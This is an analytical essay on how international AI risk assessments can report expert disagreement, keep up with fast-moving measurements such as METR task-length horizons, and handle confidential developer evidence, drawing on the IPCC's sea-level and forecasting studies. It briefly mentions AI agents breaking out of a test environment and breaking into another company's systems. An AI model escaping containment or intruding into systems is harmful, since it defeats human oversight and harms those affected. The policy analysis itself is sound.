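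Velasco and colleagues cite as a warning an international assessment of agriculture that ran from 2005 to 2008. More than 400 experts took part, and the result was critical of industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. The researchers attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policies, not to weak science. An AI assessment could also be rejected, since the countries with the most to lose from an unwelcome finding also host the companies that build the systems.

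The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) had proposed dividing the work for this reason. The UN would produce broad reports every few years with deep involvement from governments, and a separate international body would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might weaken the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The UN set up a scientist-led panel anyway, and Bengio and colleagues chose the narrower scope of their 2026 edition partly to complement the Panel's work. There are now two expert-led reports, but no AI assessment that governments have approved line by line.

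## What should a report do when experts disagree?

Even when a chair has the final say on a report's wording, or governments can veto it, the writers still have to decide what to write when well-qualified people give different probabilities. In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, Bengio and colleagues quote a pilot study on whether AI developers could soon make as much progress in two years as they made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

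If one group of experts gives an event a 20% probability and another gives it 8%, the first estimate is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and the second is "very unlikely". An author who wants a single term could average the two probabilities, which gives 14%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product). The odds are 0.25 and about 0.087, so this gives 0.147, which corresponds to a probability of about 13%. Either way, the report would say "unlikely", and readers wouldn't learn that one group had rated the event "very unlikely".

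The two averages differ more when the experts disagree more. In the same study, the experts' medians for several extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The ordinary average of 18% and 0.5% is about 9%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. The ordinary average makes sense for a reader who thinks that one of the groups is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean treats a tenfold difference in odds the same way whether the odds are high or low, so one high estimate can't dominate the result. An author who picks either method is therefore making a judgement about the experts, which here changes the answer by a factor of three.

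A single figure can also hide a disagreement about what to do. A safeguard might be worth its cost only if the chance of rapid acceleration exceeds 10%. The experts' median exceeds that threshold but the superforecasters' doesn't, so a government that sees only "14%" won't know that its decision depends on which group it believes.

### What the forecasters disagreed about

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute and described it in *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). Participants estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute measures how much more computing power an older model's methods would need to match a newer model. If the newer model uses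 twice the computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The participants were eight experts and ten superforecasters. All the experts had some experience of forecasting trends in AI, but only five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine-learning research, and METR warns that they don't represent AI specialists in general. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest, so it can move if one person changes their mind. Participants' answers to several questions also differed by several orders of magnitude.

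The most useful result is a conditional forecast, in which participants gave the probability of the same acceleration if tests showed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Under that condition, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Much of the original disagreement seems to have been about whether AI would reach that level. A government can do little with an average of 14%, but it can watch for such test results.

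Bengio and colleagues include the conditional result, but they write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", which is true only of the superforecasters. A reader could easily think that the experts had lowered their estimate from 20%.

The disagreement about extreme events, by contrast, remained even when participants assumed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. METR found from the written reasons that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), and expected this to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. Better tests of AI's research ability would do little to settle this dispute, since it is about how the rest of the world would respond.

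### How to collect and combine estimates

Several methods of expert elicitation aim to stop confident or senior people from swaying a group. In a Delphi process, experts answer privately, a facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss the differences and make new private estimates, which the facilitator combines. The discussion can reveal that two people have understood the question differently, and nobody has to defend a first answer in public.

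Both methods usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The TU Delft online lesson *Questions of interest and calibration questions* explains that researchers already know the answers to the test questions and use them to evaluate the experts objectively. The experts typically give a range for each quantity rather than a single number. If someone gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 gets little or no weight. Among equally accurate experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges. If the superforecasters in the pilot earned three times the experts' weight on test questions, the combined figure would be 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 8% = 11%.

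The case for testing experts is fairly strong. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 uses of the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more precise results than weighting them equally. Cooke was reviewing his own method, and weights naturally look good on the questions used to set them. But in a stricter check, researchers set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure combining accuracy and precision.

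How much experts should interact is less settled. Structured groups generally reduce individual biases, but when members' estimates converge, it can be hard to tell whether they learned something or just followed each other.

### Why test questions are hard to find for AI catastrophe

A good test question has an answer that the researchers know and the experts don't, and it draws on the same knowledge as the question of interest. Researchers can test a volcanologist on past eruptions, but there have been no AI catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented. METR's pilot included some general-knowledge questions, but answering these well doesn't show that someone understands how an AI system might escape control.

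The closest substitute so far is a survey about biological risk in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which Hong and colleagues gave novices access to AI. The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

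| Group | Median forecast for novices with AI who would finish the core tasks |
|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 16% |
| All respondents | 27% |
| Actual result | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and did worst on the 12 test questions, though the groups were small and the differences are noisy. More important for Cooke's method, accuracy on these questions hardly affected views on the larger risk. The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.3% among all 77 respondents and 0.18% among the 15 who did best on the test. Using only the best performers would have changed the median estimate by less than a factor of two, while the middle half of all respondents' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

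Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed the respondents the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the estimates moved much closer together. Some of that convergence may be learning and some may be conformity, but these effects can't be separated because respondents saw both the results and the forecasts. An assessment team could test this by showing half its experts only the new evidence.

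Experts who understand both AI and a field such as virology are scarce, so some researchers have used AI models to simulate experts. The models' risk estimates have sometimes correlated closely with people's. Jackson and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't make the estimates accurate, and that using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI is somewhat circular. For now, assessors can use discussion and private estimates to find out why experts disagree, but they have no good way to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk deserves more weight.

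### Sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report

Requiring experts to agree can remove a minority view from a report, just as averaging can, because the group may publish only what everyone can accept. Critics of the IPCC think this led it to understate how much sea level could rise.

The IPCC's 2007 summary of the physical science gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers and the gradual response of the ice sheets, but not the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster. Scientists had recently seen something similar on a smaller scale in Antarctica, where a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf broke up between the end of January and early March 2002 and the glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce the breakup or the faster flow.

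In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, set out at least four choices that the IPCC's authors had:

- use the existing models and explain their faults
- present several simpler estimates and discuss how credible each was
- print their range as a probable lower bound
- assume that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and make no attempt to forecast changes in it

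The IPCC's 2007 report took the last of these options, so its range for sea-level rise was narrower than the 2001 report's and had a lower top, although scientists had just learned that their ice-sheet models were worse than they had thought. The 2007 summary also didn't mention West Antarctica, though the 2001 summary had given a figure for what it might add after 2100. The impacts volume of the same assessment (IPCC, 2007) did say that near-total loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet would eventually raise the sea by around 5 m.

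Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than another consensus. Published numbers anchor people's expectations, so people tend to overlook whatever the numbers leave out. Extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* show that Oppenheimer's group had in mind earlier assessments of the ozone layer, which played down chemical reactions missing from nearly all the models until these turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole. They wanted the IPCC to use expert elicitation where models failed, and to commission short reports on particular dangers from small groups, perhaps competing ones.

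In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), five scientists who had worked on the report, including Solomon and Alley, called several of these statements misleading and pointed out that the summary did mention the missing ice flow in words. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people often ignore such caveats and that public debate frequently cited the 59 cm figure without them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, a climate scientist gave the example of the writer Bjørn Lomborg, who had used the published range to argue that rising seas were no big deal.

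The authors' better defence was that they had no reliable figure to add. Several told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available, and the papers with new estimates had missed the deadline. But they could have called their range a probable lower bound without a new figure. Within three years, several broad assessments had concluded that the rise by 2100 could exceed one metre, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists.

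The IPCC has since changed its practice. In 2013 it included rapid ice flow in its range and described separately what a partial collapse in Antarctica could add. In a 2019 text reproduced by TU Delft, it warned authors not to treat the share of models that predict an outcome as its probability unless the models cover all the relevant uncertainties. In its 2021 report, the likely range of sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was 0.63 to 1.01 m. The IPCC added in the summary itself that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out (low confidence). It still gave no probability for such a rise, but readers of the summary could now see that the top of the range was not the worst case.

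### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 range was part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Groups may do this more than individuals. Oppenheimer is one of the paper's four authors, so the paper doesn't independently confirm his earlier argument.

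Their evidence comes partly from comparing old projections with measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. They found fewer cases in which the IPCC had predicted too much.

In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes were worse than the ones the IPCC published. After John Mercer warned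 in 1978 that West Antarctic ice could disintegrate, the climate modeller Hansen (2007) noticed that scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist seemed to be treated as more authoritative.

This makes the bias plausible but doesn't establish how large or general it is. Brysse and colleagues concede that they reviewed few studies, some of which used overlapping data. The IPCC's first report predicted too much warming, and its later temperature projections were broadly in line with measurements. Models that lacked important processes could also have produced some of the underestimates, even if no scientists were being overly cautious.

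Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tests of AI models, but Parry and colleagues' respondents greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Assessors therefore can't correct for "least drama" by raising every estimate. Before publishing, they can check whether they left out a process because it is unimportant or because nobody knows how to model it, and state the reason next to the estimate.

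### Several risk models under one assessing body

Jackson and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed a version of the competing-teams idea. The experts largely agreed that there should be several models of how AI might cause harm, built on different assumptions, instead of a single official one. Some saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would compare the models and give governments an overall account.

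Comparing models can help even when their estimates are far apart. Suppose one team expects AI-assisted fraud to cost a country £200 million a year and another expects £5 billion. Both teams find that checking payments would prevent half the losses and public warnings a tenth. The government then knows that checks would prevent more than warnings, whichever team is right. It still doesn't know whether checks are worth £500 million a year, because they would save £100 million by one estimate and £2.5 billion by the other. The assessing body could tell the government which assumption produces the difference, and so what to investigate next.

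Jackson and colleagues also suggest combining the models statistically, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted the weather well, but nobody can do this for catastrophic AI risk. Agreement between models could also be misleading. If every team relies on the same benchmarks and consults the same few experts, five similar results may provide little more evidence than one. The assessing body would therefore need to report what the models share.

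Such a body would also face pressure from AI developers, who have strong commercial reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks, and from their governments. Workshop participants thought the IPCC's consensus structure had left it open to similar political pressure. Competing models provide some protection, because the body can't easily suppress an inconvenient result once a team has published it. But participants worried that the field lacks the money and people to keep even its current models up to date.

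### How to print a disagreement

According to *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, some political philosophers object that consensus reports mask legitimate disagreement between scientists. Authors can present such disagreement in several ways, which the pilot study can illustrate.

| Method | What it would look like | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 8–20% | Who disagrees, and whether anyone is outside the range |
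| Separate medians | 20% (eight AI forecasting experts) and 8% (ten superforecasters) | Why the groups differ, and how far people differ within each |
| Minority statement | Most participants thought it improbable, but some disagreed for a stated reason | How strong each side's evidence is |
| Dividing assumptions | 20.5% and 18% if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | How probable the condition is |

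A range is compact, but it should always come with a label such as "middle half of respondents". The range "8–20%", for example, only runs from one median to another, and individual answers were probably spread much more widely.

Separate medians for each group show who disagrees, as long as the report also gives the size of each group. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the 2022 forecasting tournament, reports separate medians for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median was 9% for AI specialists, 3% for all experts and 1% for superforecasters. The analysis also shows that the 9% came from only five people. Separate figures also make changes easier to follow. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the share of experts who considered "technology of the century"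 the most probable outcome for AI rose from 38% to 53% between two surveys. Superforecasters moved in the same direction. The comparison covers only people who answered both surveys, so new respondents can't explain the changes.

A correct median can mislead readers when it is reported alone. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute summarised a survey by reporting that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on one benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a very different impression.

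Minority statements work best when a few people dissent from a large majority, which wasn't the case in the pilot. Authors should give the number of dissenters and their reason, so that readers can tell whether the objection comes from one person or half the field.

The most useful thing a report can do is explain which assumptions divide the experts, because a government can then look for evidence about those assumptions. Bengio and colleagues sometimes do this well. In discussing how fast businesses will adopt AI, they report that some experts point to the quick uptake of AI tools in certain sectors, while others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however capable the technology is. They add that policies written for fast adoption may come too early and those written for slow adoption may be too weak. They don't say how many experts hold each view.

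Collecting such reasons takes work. Murphy and colleagues gathered over 460,000 words of explanations from their panel in three surveys, and someone has to read and sort them. But the result can be short. For the pilot study, an assessment report could give the two medians with the number of people behind each, the two conditional medians, and one sentence on why the groups disagree about extreme events. The assessors could add their own rating in the IPCC's terms, "limited evidence, low agreement", and leave out the 14%.

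## How can an assessment keep up with fast-moving evidence?

A rating such as "limited evidence, low agreement" describes the research on a particular date, and research on frontier AI can change before the report comes out. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to collect and hard to interpret. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio described the same dilemma when he presented the UN AI Panel's report to journalists in July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

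Faster reports can solve only part of the problem. Suppose researchers spend six months studying a risk, assessors spend six months writing about it, and a government then needs a year to introduce a safeguard. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the systems in use when the safeguard starts will handle tasks about 11 times as long as the systems the researchers tested could. Even if the assessors finished instantly, the tasks would still be about six times as long.

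### Timetables and cut-offs

*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors. The seventh will end in 2029 or 2030. The equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three years per cycle. Oweke points out that these long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, which a yearly report has to shorten or leave out.

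The *International AI Safety Report* has come out yearly so far. For the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. If the next full edition appears a year later, even the newest evidence in the current one will be about 14 months old by then. To keep the report current between the first two editions, the team issued two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

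The UN AI Panel worked even faster. Maria Ressa told journalists that the members had written the *Preliminary Report* in "about a month and a half", with figures through May, and that May already felt "like a while ago". At the same briefing, a reporter asked about two AI models that the US government had withdrawn and then allowed back only the night before, too recently for any report to include. The Panel's first full report is due in 2027.

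A cut-off date gives reviewers a stable text to comment on and lets readers see which studies the authors had a chance to consider. But important papers missed the deadline for the 2007 sea-level range, and readers had to wait years for the next full report.

### How quickly a figure for task length ages

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. For 80% success, the tasks have to be much shorter, at 25 minutes in one section and 30 in the next. Both figures come from METR's "time horizon", which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. METR calculates it in three steps:

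1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, six times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and it averages over very uneven results. According to METR's periodically updated web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

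| Published | Model | Task length for a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Best available before the cut-off | Just over 2 hours | 50% |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Best available before the cut-off | 25–30 minutes | 80% |
| UK government, June 2026 | Best available in February 2026 | 12 hours | About 50% |
| Press reports, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and others | About a working week | Not given in the headlines |

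The figures in the first two rows match METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists these as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast episode from 3 January, gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. The two-hour figure was therefore out of date by a factor of two before the *International AI Safety Report* came out. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours.

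*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK's Government Office for Science on 15 June 2026, uses the 12-hour figure and warns that it covers one kind of task at partial reliability. METR had already added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because METR had too few hard tasks.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and uses much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Bengio and colleagues had quoted a doubling time of seven months. Extending that trend from GPT-5 would have predicted 40-hour tasks in early 2028.

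The 25 minutes is for 80% success, while the working week may refer to 50%, so comparing them does not show that AI improved a hundredfold in a year. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about five and a half times the 80% one. If the working week refers to 50% success and that ratio has stayed the same, the 80% horizon is now about seven hours. That would still be ahead of the trend that Bengio and colleagues described, in which AI reaches 80% success on tasks of several hours by 2027. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. A curve through GPT-5's two points would put 99% success at tasks of about half a minute, but this is a rough extrapolation, since METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure success rates that high.

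The measurements have other weaknesses that an assessment would need to report:

- They are noisy. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out.
- The doubling time depends on the starting point. The UK government counts from four minutes in March 2024, which gives a doubling about every three months up to February 2026. Lee gives the same four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and counting from there gives almost five months.
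- Equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The results also depend on the kind of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a company post from November 2026, agents' estimated success on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents were still failing more than half the time at tasks less than a tenth as long as METR's working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work,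 with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An assessment should report both kinds of result. A government that wants to know whether AI can replace staff needs results from messier work like OpenAI's, while one worried about how fast AI is improving can learn from either, since OpenAI's success rate also doubled in seven months.

### Updates, briefs and living reviews

The simplest way to keep a report current is to publish short updates between editions. The *International AI Safety Report* did this with its key updates in 2025, but readers then had three documents to compare. If an update changes a finding, it should name the finding it replaces, or officials will keep quoting the old one.

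The UN AI Panel can issue thematic briefs, which Oweke says undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. It issued one on the AI agents that broke into another company's systems. Governments pay most attention just after an incident like that, when the facts are least settled, so an error in a brief may do more damage than one in an annual report. The Panel could limit the damage by restricting each brief to what happened and which earlier findings the incident affects, and leaving new grades for the annual report.

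Medical researchers have gone further with "living" reviews. They search for new studies on a fixed schedule, often every month, and revise their conclusions when the results justify it. The World Health Organization used a living guideline for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients. In April 2022, after a new trial, it recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at the highest risk of hospitalization. Doctors didn't have to wait for a new edition, but they had to check that they were using the current version.

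METR's web page works in a similar way for a single measurement. Its log has 17 dated entries from March 2025 to May 2026, including one on 3 March 2026 that corrected a statistical mistake affecting earlier results. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the staff to cover every model, so a living page can look more current than it is. In the months after the May entry, the page still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as not yet measured.

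Keeping a whole assessment continuously up to date would be much harder. Someone would have to search the literature on weapons, labour markets and dozens of other topics every month, and reviewers would never finish. Climate scientists update only a few central numbers between assessments and leave the rest of the IPCC's assessment as it is. Since 2023, a team led by Piers Forster has published these updates in a yearly paper, using methods close to the IPCC's. The IPCC's 2021 report put average human-caused warming at 1.07°C for 2010–2019, and the team's figure for 2015–2024 was 1.22°C.

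A yearly paper on AI indicators could cover the length of tasks that models can complete, a few safety test results and the number of reported incidents. Unlike thermometers, AI tests stop being useful once models can do nearly all the tasks in them. METR (2026) warned in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. When researchers replace a test, they need to run some older models on the new version too, as climate scientists run old and new instruments side by side. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a change in the score comes from the models and how much from the new test.

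### Expiry dates and triggers

Assessors could also print an expiry date beside a finding and tell readers where to look for newer measurements. If a quantity doubles every *T* months, a published figure is out by a factor of *k* after *T* × log₂(*k*) months. A task length that doubles every 3.6 months is out by a factor of ten after a year, and one that doubles every seven months is out by a factor of about 3.3. On either trend, a task length printed in a yearly report will be out by more than a factor of two before the next edition.

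When a finding may hold for years and then change in a day, it is better to name an event that would make the authors review it than to set an expiry date. For the February 2026 finding that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, a date six months later would have been arbitrary. A more suitable trigger would have been an event such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, which happened that July.

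Triggers based on measurements need to account for noise. Suppose assessors had promised to revise a chapter once AI reached 50% success on eight-hour tasks. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours, would have triggered the revision, but the lower end of the interval, five hours, would not. If assessors wait until the lower end passes eight hours, they will have fewer false alarms but react later. For a risk where delay is dangerous, they should use the central estimate and accept some wasted work. Someone also has to be responsible for watching the trigger, which is difficult for a panel whose members have other jobs.

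### Speed and accuracy in the COVID-19 pandemic

Rapid reviews take shortcuts to save time, such as searching fewer databases or having one person screen the studies instead of two. Before the pandemic, the evidence on their accuracy was fairly reassuring but thin. When Watt and colleagues compared rapid and full reviews of four medical procedures in 2008, the main conclusions did not differ much. But in a 2020 randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%.

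During the pandemic, fast reviews of bad studies led to serious errors. In July 2021, Hill and colleagues published a pooled analysis in which the antiparasitic drug ivermectin appeared to cut COVID-19 deaths by 56%. One of the trials was a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), which the site hosting it withdrew that month over concerns about the data. When the team later excluded suspect trials and those at high risk of bias, most of the apparent benefit disappeared. To prevent the mistake, the reviewers would have had to take the time to ask for the patients' records, because searching more databases would not have revealed the problem.

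Peer review was not a reliable protection either. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths in COVID-19 patients. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug within days. The journal retracted the study in early June, after the company that supplied the data refused to let independent auditors see it.

Waiting for peer review would also have led to more deaths. On 16 June 2020, British researchers announced in a press release that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated patients by about a third. The UK adopted it the same day, before a preprint was available, and the result held up. It came from a large randomised trial with a published plan, so doctors had good reason to trust it early. An AI assessment can likewise accept early results from well-designed studies whose methods are public, while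 waiting for confirmation of surprising results from data that nobody else has seen.

### Preprints and company posts as sources

An AI assessment that relied only on peer-reviewed papers would miss most of the evidence on current systems. METR publishes its measurements on its own website, and OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks appeared in a company post.

Preprints can change after an assessment has cited them. The current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, while the GPT-5 results that tdo lists put o3 at 92 minutes. Assessors should record which version they cite and the date they read it.

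Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's post includes success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing certain kinds of code, but a company with a product to sell could have published only the first. Bengio and colleagues mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, which is a simple and useful warning. An assessment could also make its confidence in a result depend on whether anyone outside the company has reproduced it, though that wouldn't help with results that companies don't publish at all.

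### Using AI to find and draft evidence

AI could shorten the assessors' own part of the delay. Buck and colleagues distinguish three ways the IPCC could use AI: finding relevant papers, drafting the synthesis, and helping readers search the finished report. The case for finding papers is strongest, because the IPCC must handle tens of thousands of them. The UN AI Panel's estimate of a 60% saving in some settings also suggests that AI could do much of the screening.

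Checking a random sample of the papers an AI model rejects can still leave many relevant ones undetected. Suppose the model rejects 9,000 of 10,000 papers, and a person reads 300 of the rejected ones, chosen at random, and finds none relevant. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 1% of the rejected papers, or about 90, could still be relevant. That would be too many to miss if the chapter were based on 200 papers. Authors could also test whether the model finds the papers that specialists already consider essential.

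Drafting requires judgement about which studies to believe, and AI is weaker at that. In METR's November tests, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Grading evidence for a report is a different task, but there too no automatic check can establish whether the answer is right.

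Buck and colleagues would object to a machine-written synthesis even if AI drafted perfectly. The IPCC's authority comes partly from hundreds of scientists and many governments working out a shared view, and a machine-written synthesis would skip that work. They also expect that interest groups could use AI to produce rival "shadow" versions of a report from the same literature, and that chatbots could blur the IPCC's uncertainty terms when they summarise it. Such blurring matters for any calibrated report, because readers lose the stated probability and confidence level if a chatbot turns "likely (medium confidence)" into "scientists expect". An assessment of AI must also manage a conflict of interest, since the companies that sell the best drafting tools are among its subjects.

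AI could reasonably screen papers, flag new results that might set off a trigger, and look for findings that contradict each other, while people assign the grades. An automated consistency check might have caught the UN AI Panel's two different statements about deepfakes in elections, which 40 people missed.

### Which findings need a date

Some parts of a report go out of date much more slowly than others, so authors can concentrate their updates on the parts that change fastest. For example, UK government officials first wrote their AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. They kept the list of main uncertainties broadly the same, including how fast AI will improve and how widely people will use it, but had to completely rewrite the evidence behind it.

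| Kind of finding | Example from Bengio and colleagues | What to print with it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | AI succeeds half the time on tasks of just over two hours | Model, test date, success rate and expiry date |
| Limit on ability | AI cannot independently carry out projects lasting several days | Date, and the result that would overturn it |
| Amount of use or harm | At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week | Date of the count |
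| Mechanism | Models score too high on tests whose questions were in their training data | No expiry date, but a review in each edition |
| Evidence gap | Too little is public about how companies train and test their models | What would fill the gap |

Statements about what AI cannot do are the most dangerous to leave undated. Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days. Nine months later, the best models METR tested were completing week-long tasks. Real projects are messier than METR's tests, so the statement may still be partly true, but an official who read it without a date could easily plan for outdated systems.

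Findings about mechanisms last longer than numbers because they don't depend on one model. However capable models become, developers still won't be able to recall published weights, and failing a test won't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A government can base a law on findings like these and put the numbers in a schedule that officials can revise more often.

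## How can an assessment use confidential evidence?

Frequent updates don't help with unpublished evidence. A developer may know that its newest model failed a safety test and tell no one outside the company. A report that leaves out such evidence may be wrong about the most capable systems. But if assessors use it, readers have to trust them, because a traceable account is of little use when it cites a document that readers can't see.

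### What developers know and others don't

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "information asymmetry" between companies and society. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and the law requires only some disclosures, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine against common standards.

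According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. They also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Few sceptics could repeat the work, as they could in most sciences, because training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

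Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may withhold details of their training data to protect intellectual property or the security of a model, although doing so can also hide the use of copyrighted material. The UN AI Panel notes that testers increasingly keep their questions private, because a model that has seen the answers in its training data can score well without having the ability being tested. Publishing the questions would let readers check the test but would also make it unreliable for later models. A full account of how a model helped someone handle a dangerous virus could help an attacker as much as a reviewer.

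### What the asterisks tell a reader

Bengio and colleagues use an asterisk to mark "industry-affiliated" references, meaning papers that a for-profit AI company published or that have more than half their authors at such companies. The asterisks show readers where a finding depends on the companies' own word. For example, all three references for the statement that developers added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 have asterisks. Company documents are the natural source for what companies decided, but not independent evidence that the models were dangerous.

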